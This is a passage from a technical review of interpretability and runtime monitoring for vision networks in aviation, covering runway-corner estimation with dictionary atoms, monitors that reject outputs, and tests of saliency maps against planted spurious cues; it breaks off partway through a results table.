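The calculation is sensitive to small errors because the runway is far away. The camera assumed in the group's data set covers 60 degrees with 1,024 pixels, so a runway 45 m wide appears about 8 pixels wide from 5 km. A program that judged distance from that width alone would be off by more than 500 m if it measured the width wrong by one pixel. The real calculation also uses the runway's length, but Valentin and colleagues still warn that errors of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the approach path.

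The images come from LARDv2, a public data set that Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues built from five image generators (*LARD 2.0*, 2026). The Stanford group used four of them: the flight simulator X-Plane, Google Earth Studio, and the satellite maps ArcGIS and Bing Maps. A shared scenario file sets the time and the aircraft's position and attitude, and each generator draws its own version of that scene. The distance to the runway ranges from 6,000 m down to 280 m. LARDv2 covers 260 airports and reserves about half of them for testing, so the test runways do not appear in the training images.

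The researchers cropped each image to a window of 224 by 224 pixels containing the runway, to stand in for a separate runway finder that a full system would need. About 64% of the images come from airports with parallel runways, so in these they showed which runway they meant by painting a small square in the top left corner, coloured red for the left runway, blue for the right and green for the centre.

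### From image patches to a position

The network, DINOv2-S, is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. It uses a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes a vector of 384 numbers per patch. During this computation, a mechanism called attention repeatedly mixes information between patches, so each final vector corresponds to one patch but may contain information from anywhere in the image.

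A small output head turns the 256 vectors into corner positions. For each corner k, it has a list of 384 weights, w_k, and does the following:

1. It multiplies each patch vector z_p by the weights, number by number, and adds up the products. The sum, w_k · z_p, is the patch's logit.
2. It converts the logits into positive weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function: α_p = exp(logit of p) / Σ exp(logit of q), where the sum is over all 256 patches.
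3. It takes the weighted average of the patch centres c_p, so the corner's estimated position is Σ α_p × c_p.

For example, three patches centred 7, 21 and 35 pixels from the left edge might have logits of 0, 3 and 2. The exponentials are 1, 20.1 and 7.4, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.035, 0.705 and 0.260. The estimated position is the weighted average of the patch centres, 24.1 pixels. An average can fall between patch centres, so the network can be accurate to a pixel or two with patches 14 pixels wide. Adding 5 to all three logits would multiply every exponential by the same factor and leave the estimate at 24.1.

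The head has only 4 × 384 = 1,536 weights. Valentin and colleagues kept it this small so that it could do little of the computation. They analysed the patch vectors, which must already contain whatever the network has computed about the runway.

### Splitting the patch vectors into atoms

A single number among the 384 usually doesn't stand for one recognisable thing. According to the linear representation theory, which the group adopts, a transformer instead represents a concept as a direction in the space of vectors. A patch with a runway edge under a hazy sky would have some amount of an "edge" direction added to some amount of a "haze" direction. Each such direction is an atom, written d, and the amount of it in a given patch is x:

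z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂

At most eight of the 512 amounts may differ from zero. The researchers didn't choose the atoms by hand. They used an algorithm called K-SVD, which looks for the atoms and amounts that solve

minimise ‖Z − DX‖² over D and X, with at most 8 non-zero entries in each column of X

The columns of Z are the patch vectors, the columns of D are the 512 atoms, and each column of X holds the amounts for one patch. The double bars stand for squaring every entry of the difference and adding up the squares. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, explain how the algorithm alternates between two steps:

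- With the atoms fixed, it finds the amounts for each vector. It picks the atom that overlaps most with the vector, subtracts as much of that atom as fits, and repeats this on the remainder until it has used its quota.
- It then improves the atoms one at a time. It gathers the vectors that use a given atom, subtracts what the other atoms contribute to them, and replaces the atom with the direction that best fits what is left.

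Suppose a two-dimensional vector is (4, 3) and the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The overlaps are 4, 3 and 5, so the algorithm picks the third atom, and five units of it reproduce the vector exactly. Four units of the first atom plus three of the second would also reproduce it, but a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions can give a common combination its own atom.

The Stanford group fitted the atoms to about 237,000 vectors from 47,472 test images. From each image they took the vectors for the four patches the head weighted most, plus one that summarises the whole image. They limited the patches because background would otherwise have dominated the fit. On held-out vectors from the same selection, eight atoms reproduced more than 90% of the variance.

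They then used the same atoms to encode all 12 million patches in the test images, nearly all of which show background. The paper gives no figure for how well the atoms reproduce these patches.

### Sorting atoms by where they fire

An atom fires on a patch if its amount there is not zero. For each atom, the researchers calculated the share of patches on which it fires in each of the four image sources. They summarised how much the four rates differ by the coefficient of variation:

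CV = standard deviation of the four rates / mean of the four rates

Suppose one atom fires on 0.10, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.10 of the patches in the four sources. The mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.007, so the CV is about 0.07. Another atom fires on 0.30, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.00 of the patches. Its mean is 0.08 and its standard deviation is 0.127, so its CV is about 1.6. The highest possible CV with four sources is about 1.73, for an atom that fires in only one of them.

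Valentin and colleagues call an atom contentful if its CV is below the median for all atoms, and stylistic if it is above. Every source shows runways on approach, so an atom that responds to runway edges should fire about equally often in all of them. An atom that responds to the way X-Plane draws grass should fire mostly in X-Plane images. The sorting doesn't use the network's errors, so an atom can't be labeled contentful simply because it helps the prediction.

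As a check, the researchers looked at the image patches that most strongly activated certain atoms. The contentful atoms responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, and the stylistic ones to rendering artefacts and ground textures. This is encouraging, but they show only eight of the 512 atoms and describe the selection as "slightly curated". *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used a stricter procedure for a similar question. For each layer, 640 pictures were drawn at random, including some from the network's ordinary units for comparison. The researchers then rated how interpretable each picture was without knowing whether it came from an ordinary unit.

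The place where an atom fires can also be misleading about what caused it to fire, because attention has already mixed information from the whole image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a "despair" feature in another vision transformer that fired most strongly on a patch of floor but was caused by spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Features of this kind made up about 14% of those inspected in the layer where they were most common.

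The landing network must move information between patches in the same way. The coloured square is in the top left patch, but the head can only pick out the left runway if the vectors at that runway's corners differ from those at its neighbour's. An atom that fires on a threshold marking could therefore represent "threshold marking of the chosen runway" and depend on the square as well as the marking.

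### How much the head relies on each kind of atom

To measure how much the output depends on an atom, Valentin and colleagues define a reliance score:

score = ‖W d‖ × E|x|

The rows of W are the head's four weight vectors, so W d has four entries, one for each corner. Each entry is the change in a patch's logit for that corner when the patch contains one more unit of the atom, and ‖W d‖ is the length of the vector these four changes form. E|x| is the atom's average absolute amount over all patches, counting zero where it doesn't fire.

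If one unit of an atom adds 0.3 and 0.4 to the logits for two corners and nothing for the others, ‖W d‖ is 0.5. If the atom fires on 2% of patches with an average amount of 5, E|x| is 0.1 and the score is 0.05. The share of reliance on content is the sum of the contentful atoms' scores divided by the sum for all atoms.

The group did this for two versions of the network. One started from DINOv2 weights, pretrained on a large collection of general images. The other had the same design but started from random weights and trained on the runway images for twice as long. The figures are averages over five training runs of each version.

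| | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, training images | 1.6 pixels | 1.7 pixels |
| Mean error, test images | 4.39 pixels | 7.45 pixels |
| Median error, test images | 1.91 pixels | 3.19 pixels |
| Reliance on contentful atoms | 81.7% (± 5.4) | 79.8% (± 4.4) |

The median test image had an average corner error of 1.91 pixels, which the researchers regard as typically acceptable for calculating the aircraft's position. The mean is more than twice as high because of a long tail of difficult images, many with the runway hidden or partly out of frame.

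The paper's abstract says the head places "almost all" of its weight on contentful atoms, which somewhat overstates a share of 82%. Under the earlier definition of valid grounds, the runway's features should be sufficient for the output, within some tolerance. Whether an 18% share for stylistic atoms is tolerable depends on how far those atoms can move a corner, and the score can't be converted into pixels.

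### The score does not track accuracy

The pretrained network and the one trained from scratch were almost equally accurate on the training images, but on the test images the one trained from scratch had a mean error 70% higher. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks' shares of reliance on content are statistically indistinguishable and that the score cannot explain this gap in accuracy. If networks coped with unfamiliar runways by relying on valid features, the pretrained network should have had a clearly higher share.

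With five runs of each version, the comparison could have detected only a large difference, about seven percentage points or more if the ± figures are standard deviations.

Another possible explanation is that both versions rely on the runway to the same degree, but the pretrained one locates its edges more precisely. A network can rely on the right features and still be inaccurate, like the one in the earlier example that followed a worn centreline.

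The researchers also suggest that both versions do well on the test images because they focus on contentful atoms. The results don't support this, because the study has no network that scored low on content and also did badly on the images. LARDv2 could supply one. Bougacha and colleagues trained runway detectors on images from a single source, and the detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on those but poorly on images from all the other sources. A landing network trained only on X-Plane would probably fail in the same way. If it too scored about 80% on content, the score would not help much in finding shortcuts.

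### What counts as content

Splitting the atoms at the median makes half of them contentful by construction. A network that had learned only shortcuts would still have 256 contentful atoms. Whether an atom counts as contentful also depends on all the others. An atom that fires equally often in three sources and never in the fourth has a CV of 0.58, which may be above or below the median. The group chose the median because it is simple and leaves no threshold to tune. This protects against picking a threshold that makes the result look better, but the cutoff for "contentful" then varies from one network to the next.

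A more serious difficulty is that a cue shared by all four sources counts as content. Valentin and colleagues give the example of clear skies. Every image in LARDv2 shows good weather because some of the generators cannot produce anything else, so an atom that responds to a clear sky would fire evenly across the sources and be classed as a runway feature. If the network relied on that atom, it could perform poorly under overcast skies, and the score would not reveal this risk.

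The painted stripes at the start of the runway are a less clear case. LARDv2 leaves out runways without them. An atom for the stripes is a good reason for an output if the operational design domain also excludes those runways, and a shortcut if it doesn't.

The four sources may also be less independent than they seem. Bougacha and colleagues found that detectors trained on ArcGIS images worked reasonably well on Bing Maps images, and vice versa. They had expected this because both sources drape flat satellite photographs over the terrain. Finding that a cue is stable across these two therefore adds little evidence beyond testing it on one of them.

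*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a theoretical reason to want many more sources. It studies a training method that looks for features whose relation to the right answer is the same in every source. In the paper's linear model, the method isolates the valid features only if there are more sources than dimensions in which the unreliable, source-specific features can vary. With fewer sources, the result depends partly on unreliable features. The theorem concerns training rather than the sorting of atoms, so it doesn't carry over directly. Still, runway images can differ in lighting, season, vegetation, haze, camera and much else, and four sources are few by comparison.

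The sorting is also weaker than the method they studied because it compares only how often an atom fires in each source. A shadow beside the runway might cover 1% of patches in every source, yet fall to the left of the runway in most images from one source and to the right in most images from another. An atom that fires on the shadow would have a CV near zero even though it points to the wrong place in half the sources.

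The split could also err the other way, by counting runway features as stylistic. *DB-KSVD* reports that its algorithm produced many pairs of nearly parallel atoms when applied to a language model. If the landing dictionary has one atom for a runway edge in X-Plane images and a nearly parallel one for the same edge in satellite images, both would count as stylistic. Part of the 18% could then be reliance on runway edges.

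### Whether the atoms are the network's own features

All of this assumes that the atoms correspond to something the network uses, and a good reconstruction doesn't establish that. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders, the more common tool for splitting activations into atoms. The test used artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. The autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43%.

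They also trained autoencoders on a language model, with some of the autoencoders' parts frozen at random values. A partly random autoencoder scored 0.87 on how interpretable its atoms looked, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one.

K-SVD is a different algorithm, and the landing dictionary reproduces more of the variance, so these figures don't apply to it directly. There is a mathematical condition under which the amounts for a vector are unique and an algorithm of this family is certain to find them. If each vector mixes k atoms, the condition is

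k < ½ × (1 + 1/μ)

where μ is the largest overlap between any two atoms, from 0 for perpendicular atoms to 1 for parallel ones. For k = 8, μ has to be below 1/15, so every pair of atoms must be within about 4 degrees of perpendicular. A dictionary with nearly parallel atoms is nowhere close to this. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the landing atoms may be fine anyway, but there is no guarantee to fall back on.

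Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, raise a related doubt about the family of transformers the landing network belongs to. They split the activations of a larger DINOv2 model into 32,000 atoms and found signs that a sum of a few independent directions doesn't fully describe the activations. They also note that ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to find different atoms each time they are trained. The landing study averages its scores over five training runs but doesn't check whether the same atoms appear in each.

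### No atom was removed

The most direct way to test whether an output depends on an atom is to remove the atom and see whether the output changes. Valentin and colleagues leave this test to future work. Their score multiplies how active an atom is by how strongly the head's weights respond to it, which is closer to a causal measure than activity alone but is still calculated without removing any atoms. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

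*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports such a test on seven kinds of object that an image classifier was known to recognise partly by a false cue, such as the graffiti often found on freight cars. It identified the internal feature for each cue from a single image of that kind of object and removed it. The classifier then got better at telling real examples from images containing only the cue, with its score rising from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. Overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 84.9% to 84.8%. The removed features therefore influenced the output, but the classifier could do without them.

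The same test would be easier on the landing network, because the head acts directly on the vectors that the atoms make up. To remove atom d, a researcher would replace each patch vector z with z − x d and rerun the head, but not the transformer. The researcher could remove all the stylistic atoms at once, measure how many pixels the corners move, and compare that with the effect of removing the same number of contentful atoms.

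The head also reads the part of each vector that the eight atoms don't reproduce. This remainder is up to 10% of the variance in the patches used for the fit and an unknown amount elsewhere, and the reliance shares don't include it. If the predicted corners stayed accurate with every atom removed, the head would be relying partly on the remainder.

### Two problems in the formula for reliance

Two further objections are not in the paper. They are inferences from its formulas, and nobody has yet tested them on the network itself.

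The score, ‖W d‖ × E|x|, can be high for an atom that has no effect. Suppose an atom is equally active on all 256 patches of an image. It adds the same number to every logit, and the softmax cancels it out, as in the three-patch example. The corners don't move, but the score is still positive.

This score can rank an atom that has no effect above one that has a large effect. For example, two atoms might each add 1 per unit to the logit for one corner. The first is present in an amount of 1 on every patch, so its score is 1, but it has no effect because it raises every patch's logit equally. The second marks the corner itself and is present in an amount of 10 on that patch alone, so its score is 10/256, or about 0.04. It multiplies the corner patch's exponential by about 22,000, yet the first atom's score is about 26 times as high.

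Such atoms may well exist. K-SVD as the group describes it doesn't subtract the average vector first, so some atom probably has to represent whatever nearly all the patches have in common. That atom would fire at a similar rate in every source, so it would count as contentful and raise the 82%. A haze atom that covered whole X-Plane images would raise the stylistic share instead, so the overall error could go in either direction.

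Background patches cause a milder version of the same problem. If the logit of patch p changes by a small amount ε, the estimated position moves by about

ε × α_p × (c_p − estimated position)

A patch with almost no weight α_p has almost no influence on the corner, yet E|x| counts it as much as any other patch. Fel and colleagues use a very similar score and cite a proof that it is the best measure of importance when the head is linear, but the softmax makes the landing head nonlinear. A better score would measure how much an atom's amount varies between the patches of one image, and give more weight to the patches the head uses.

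The other objection is that nobody knows what share a head with random weights would get. Half of the atoms are contentful, but 50% may not be the right comparison for 82%, because the score depends on an atom's average activity across all four sources, which favors atoms that fire in every source.

Imagine that the contentful atoms all fire on 2% of patches in every source, and the stylistic atoms all fire on 2% of patches in one source and nowhere else. When they do fire, all have the same average strength. If the sources are equally large, the average activity of a stylistic atom is then a quarter of that of a contentful one. K-SVD gives every atom the same length, so a head with random weights responds to all of them about equally strongly. Its share of reliance on content would be

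1 / (1 + ¼) = 80%

This is almost exactly what both trained networks scored. The example is extreme, because most stylistic atoms presumably fire at least a little in more than one source, which would lower the random head's share. But contentful atoms may be more active within each source, which would raise it. The random head's true share could be well below 82% or close to it.

The researchers have the atoms and their amounts for every patch, so they could check this with very little computing by drawing a few hundred random heads and recalculating the share for each. If the trained head scored far above all of them, the 82% would be evidence about what it relies on. Otherwise, the figure would mainly reflect how the atoms are distributed over the four sources, which might also explain why the two versions of the network came out the same. Korznikov and colleagues recommend such random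 comparisons as a routine check on sparse autoencoders.

### The researchers' replies and plans

Valentin and colleagues offer their result only as necessary evidence, because a network must at least keep content apart from style and rely mostly on content. They think modern networks are too large and entangled for a full account of every decision. This limited claim answers the complaint that the test can miss a shared cue, but it doesn't answer the objection that the test excludes very little if a head with random weights also passes.

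Besides removing atoms one by one, they plan to check how completely the dictionary covers the network's features and how stable the results are when the network is retrained. They also want a formal specification of which atoms should be contentful for a given task. The sorting is currently purely statistical, so an engineer who thinks a landing network needs an atom for each runway edge has no way to specify that. Someone would again have to decide what belongs in the specification, but reviewers would at least have definite requirements to dispute.

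The group has already built a runtime monitor that uses the same atoms, and presents it as a response to European guidance on learned systems. It plans to combine the monitor with checks on the output. So far, the group has studied one task and one network design.

LARDv2 would also allow a test that needs no atoms. Because the generators render the same scenes, a researcher could crop the four versions of a scene identically and compare the network's corner errors. The runway and the approach are the same in each version, so a consistent difference in error would show that the look of the image affects the output, and by how many pixels. The comparison would need some care because satellite photographs from different years may show different paint, and the position of the same corner can differ by a few metres between sources. Bougacha and colleagues have already measured the corner positions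 separately for each source, which solves the second problem.

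## Checking the grounds of each output during flight

A check made before approval describes a network's behaviour on test images. For example, the landing network's 82% reliance on contentful atoms is an average over about 12 million image patches, and a VeriX proof covers one image and its near copies. In service, the network receives new images, and it may use the runway in one and something misleading in the next, as the taxiing network did when it mistook a side marking for the centreline.

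A runtime monitor checks each output as the network produces it and can reject any of them. It can examine the input, the output or the network's internal features, which are the three targets that Valentin and colleagues find in European guidance. Researchers tested all the monitors described here on stored or simulated images, not in flight.

### What each kind of monitor can miss

An input monitor checks whether the situation lies within the operational design domain, or whether the image resembles the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this is a poor substitute for checking whether the output is right. A network can fail on an image that resembles its training data and succeed on an unfamiliar one. When they brightened a set of photographs by a factor of two, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%,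 so a monitor that rejected every brightened photograph would have discarded correct outputs for four in five of them.

An output monitor can catch an impossible position but not a wrong one that looks plausible. A monitor of internal features could in principle reject a plausible output when the features that usually support it are missing. However, this monitor relies on the network's own processing of the image, which may itself be faulty.

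Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three simple monitors on a network that draws a box around the runway. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach. Another checked four properties of the image, such as brightness, against their range in training. The third checked whether values from the network's last layer before the output fell within the range seen for correct detections. On 2,212 images of 79 new runways, the network was wrong on 20.2%. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all images, and the last follows from them:

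| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Approach conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors rejected about half of the errors, but they also rejected so many correct outputs that the accepted ones were only slightly more reliable than before. Rejecting images at random would have left the error rate at 20.2%, and the two input monitors barely improved on that.

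The order changed when the researchers corrupted the images. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The image-property monitor rejected every image, whereas the internal-feature monitor let through errors on 76.9%. But in the thickest artificial fog, the image-property monitor rejected 95% of images even though the network was wrong on only 29%.

### Looking for runway features inside the network

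Guérin and colleagues call an input out-of-model-scope if the network gets it wrong. Valentin and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for an input whose internal features don't include the task-relevant ones the output depends on. Their monitor uses the 512 atoms they had already found in the landing network and sorted into contentful and stylistic ones.

For each image, the monitor averages the patch vectors, giving most weight to the patches that determine the corner positions. It then splits this average into at most eight atoms. Let a_j be 1 if atom j is among them and 0 if not. The estimated probability that the image is in scope is

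p = σ(b + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + β₅₁₂a₅₁₂), with b ≤ 0 and every β_j ≥ 0

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. The bias b is zero or negative, so an image with no relevant atoms gets a probability of at most one half. The weights β are zero or positive, so an active atom can only raise the probability.

With a bias of −2 and three atoms weighted 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the probability is σ(−2) = 0.12 when no atom is active. Activating the first two raises it to σ(0.5) = 0.62, and activating all three raises it to σ(1.3) = 0.79. Unlike with many other monitors, an engineer can see which missing atom lowered the score.

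The researchers fitted the weights with a penalty on their sum, which pushed most weights to zero. At one setting of the penalty, 34 of the 512 atoms remained, and 78% of those were contentful, compared with the 50% expected from a random choice. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, which is the chance that a randomly chosen in-scope image scores higher than a randomly chosen out-of-scope one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor would score 1. AUROC doesn't give a false alarm rate, which depends on where the engineer sets the cut-off.

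The out-of-scope images in this test were crops that left out all four runway corners. The result shows that the monitor can detect a missing runway, which is useful if an earlier stage crops the wrong part of the picture. The test didn't check whether the monitor can detect an output reached for the wrong reason. If the runway is in view but the network bases a corner position on a shadow, the runway atoms may all be active, and the monitor would then accept the output.

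The formula makes this harder to fix. Because no weight can be negative, no atom can lower the score, and a misleading stripe that activates an "edge" atom would raise it. The fit also selected the 34 atoms by how well they distinguish the two kinds of crop, not by how much they influence the corner positions. The paper doesn't report a harder test that keeps the runway in view and checks whether the score falls when the corner errors are large.

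### Predicting that the aircraft will leave the runway

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, built a monitor for TaxiNet that uses the camera image to predict whether the whole system will fail. They labelled an image as a failure if it came from a state in the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the aircraft would end up off the runway. They trained a separate image classifier on 240,000 labelled images from three airports, taken in the morning and at night, and tested it on evening images from those airports and two new ones.

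With the usual cut-off, a failure probability of 0.5, the detector flagged 98.0% of failures on average and judged 94.3% of all images correctly. To miss fewer failures, the researchers lowered the cut-off to about 0.02, the value that would flag 99.5% of a separate set of failure images. In the test, the detector then flagged 99.2% of failures, but its accuracy fell to 89.8%.

The detector did worse at the new airports, on either accuracy or the share of failures it flagged. At San Francisco it flagged 99.9% of failures but was only about 71% accurate, so nearly all of its mistakes were false alarms. At Newark under a clear sky it flagged 98.1% of failures, short of the 99.5% target. The mathematical guarantee behind that target holds only for images drawn from the same conditions as the calibration set.

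A simpler approach would label an image as a failure whenever TaxiNet's estimate is wrong by more than some threshold. Chakraborty and colleagues found that these labels matched the tube poorly at every threshold they tried, because the aircraft recovered from some large errors, while some small ones built up until it left the runway.

They also trained five copies of TaxiNet from different starting weights and flagged images on which the copies disagreed. In some unsafe states the five agreed on a wrong estimate, and in some states near the centreline they disagreed although the aircraft stayed on the runway. The researchers compare the methods on maps of the starting states but don't report recall or accuracy for the alternatives. They also judge the alternatives against the same tube they used to produce their own detector's labels. This seems fair if leaving the runway is the failure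 that matters, but the labels would need recalculating if the speed or control law changed.

### Checking the output against the runway's known shape

An earlier landing network by Valentin and colleagues, from 2025, outputs a standard deviation σ for each corner coordinate as well as the coordinate itself. Its training penalty for one coordinate is essentially

error² / (2σ²) + ln σ

For an error of 2 pixels, the penalty is 2.0 if σ is 1, about 1.2 if σ is 2 and about 1.5 if σ is 4. The penalty is lowest when σ equals the size of the error, so training favors accurate estimates of uncertainty.

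On validation images, the version the researchers examined most closely had a mean error of 0.80 pixels and a typical σ of about 1 pixel. They suggest increasing σ by about 20% to make it fully reliable on those images. They appear to have split training and validation images at random, so the same runways probably occur in both. Dario and colleagues split theirs by runway because images of one runway are too alike for a random split to be a fair test.

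Valentin and colleagues warn that the network may be confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images. They therefore added a consistency check, adapted from the one that satellite navigation receivers use to find a faulty satellite signal:

1. A program finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the four predicted corners.
2. It calculates where the corners would appear in the image from there.
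3. It compares these points with the network's corners, scales each difference by σ, and adds up the squares.
4. If the total exceeds a threshold, it rejects the output.

Four corners give eight coordinates, and position and attitude take six numbers to specify, which leaves two degrees of freedom for the check. If the errors follow the predicted distributions, the error score of a good output exceeds a threshold t with probability e^(−t/2). A threshold of 9.2 would therefore reject 1% of good outputs.

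In one image, the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. The researchers applied an error of the same size to all the validation images, and the totals were clearly separate from those of the unaltered predictions. This is good evidence that the check detects that fault, but it can't detect corner errors that are consistent with one another. If the network picked out a parallel runway of the same size, the four corners would match the known shape and the check would probably pass them.

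Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate how far wrong the position could be after the check has passed. Their bound for each direction is

g × λ + k × s

Here λ is the size of misfit at which a fault has a small, chosen probability of escaping the check. The factor g converts that misfit into metres for the most damaging fault, and k × s allows for ordinary noise. If the bound exceeds the limit for safe operation, the system signals that it is unavailable.

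With only four corners, the method can cover a fault in just one, because it needs three good corners to fix the position and attitude, but the misplaced far end involved two. The bounds are also wide. In a simulated view from 1 km, with corner errors of 1 pixel, the bound along the approach was over 400 m. Using 20 points on the runway instead of four reduced it to about 32 m. Knowing the aircraft's attitude from other instruments cut the bound at 2 km from over 700 m to under 140 m.

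These figures assume that each corner fails independently with probability 10⁻⁴. Bruvik and colleagues chose that probability because they lacked data, and a shortcut could easily move several corners at once.

### Putting slightly altered inputs to a vote

*DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) proposes certifying individual outputs without looking inside the network. The method makes 1,000 copies of the input with small random changes and counts how many get the same label as the original. If the count exceeds a threshold, it accepts the label; otherwise it flags the input for a person to examine. The size of the changes and the threshold differ from label to label. A variant adds an "unknown" category, so people need to examine only the doubtful cases.

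The researchers intend DEM for aerospace but tested it on small photographs of animals and vehicles. DEM had to catch adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to cause a wrong label. For one network, it caught 88% to 99% of these, depending on the label, while an earlier method, LID, caught 43% to 57%. But DEM accepted only 51% of the genuine cat pictures, compared with 99% of the frogs. The researchers conclude that the results overall do not meet aerospace certification standards.

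The test excluded every photograph that the network ordinarily got wrong, so it doesn't cover ordinary mistakes. It is also a poor test for shortcuts. A network that relies on the direction of the shadows would give the same answer on nearly all 1,000 copies, because small random changes leave the shadows in place.

### False alarms and what happens next

Even at a very low rate, false alarms add up over a flight. Bruvik and colleagues aim for a rate of 10⁻⁵. If that applied to each image, a system checking 30 images a second for three minutes would raise a false alarm on about one approach in 20, assuming the alarms were independent.

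One remedy for false alarms is to act only after several rejections in a row. Păsăreanu and colleagues modelled such a guard for TaxiNet. The guard applies rules to the values of internal units and aborts after a set number of consecutive failed checks. However, consecutive images are very similar, so one false alarm makes another more likely. Waiting also delays the response to a real fault.

A taxiing aircraft can slow down or stop. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated a fallback that slowed the aircraft by 0.01 m per second for each flagged image, which reduced the unsafe share of the states they studied from 25.75% to 14.83%. Their system ran at 25 images a second, so stopping from 5 m per second would take 20 seconds and 50 m if every image were flagged. This may be why many states stayed unsafe. In another fallback, the control law used a simulated GPS reading, with typical errors of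 1 m and 1 degree, whenever the detector flagged an image. That also made the unsafe share much smaller.

A landing aircraft has to keep flying when a monitor rejects the network's output. Bruvik and colleagues would switch to secondary instruments, but they also promote vision for approaches where GPS is unavailable or degraded, so GPS can't always be the fallback. Without a fallback, the crew might have to break off the approach. The three monitors in the runway detection study together rejected 39% of the network's correct outputs. If each rejection ended an approach, crews would routinely break off approaches. Dario and colleagues consider this level of availability too low for safety-critical use.

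### Blind spots in common

A monitor that learns from the same kind of data as the network can fail in the same situations. On one test runway, yellow lines caused TaxiNet to make errors, and the failure detector predicted those failures poorly because none of its training runways had such lines. Training five copies of TaxiNet didn't solve this problem, since all five could be wrong together. The landing network's atoms have a similar weakness, because an atom for clear skies would count as contentful and could help an image pass the monitor.

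The geometric check is more independent, because the runway's surveyed dimensions don't come from the training images. It still takes σ from the network, and if σ is too large, a bad set of corners may pass. A position from another instrument could reveal that a consistent set of corners belongs to the wrong runway, provided the position error is smaller than the distance between the two runways.

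## How well explanation methods find false cues planted on purpose

Researchers found several misleading cues in the aviation networks, but nobody knows how many they missed, because nobody knows everything the networks learned. Planting a cue creates a test with a known answer. The experimenter adds a false cue to the training data, such as a tag on every image of one class, and confirms that the trained network relies on it. Someone who doesn't know about the tag then tries to find it with an explanation method. Running the same method on a network trained without the tag shows how often the method gives false alarms.

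### Maps that ignore the network

An easier first test is to check that an attribution map of a trained network looks different from a map of a network that has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a classifier's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input, and redrew the maps at each stage.

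The gradient, the simplest kind of map, shows how much the output changes per small change in each pixel. Gradient maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which scores coarse regions of the image. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained network.

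Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, gave a result that could mislead a person. The outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, even though the positive and negative scores had lost almost all correlation with the original ones as soon as the top layers were random.

They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had used its shape.

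*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified gives different results when the network's weights are randomized. DeepLIFT SHAP's results also changed, which is mildly reassuring for the Citation study, since DeepSHAP is essentially the same method. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites a finding by Yona and Greenfeld that the result of this check depends on the data, so the check isn't enough on its own. Researchers still use it, for example on a vision transformer in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). A map that passes depends on the network's weights, but it could still highlight the wrong part of the picture.

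### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared with only one class. The tag, for example, was on the hand X-rays of children before puberty.

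To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the network had not assigned to the cue's class and counted how many switched to that class. They called the network "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class. This intervention needs no explanation method, but only someone who already knows the cue can use it.

They then compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 in the table would be a perfect match. The researchers treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. All the images contain the tag.

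| Method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
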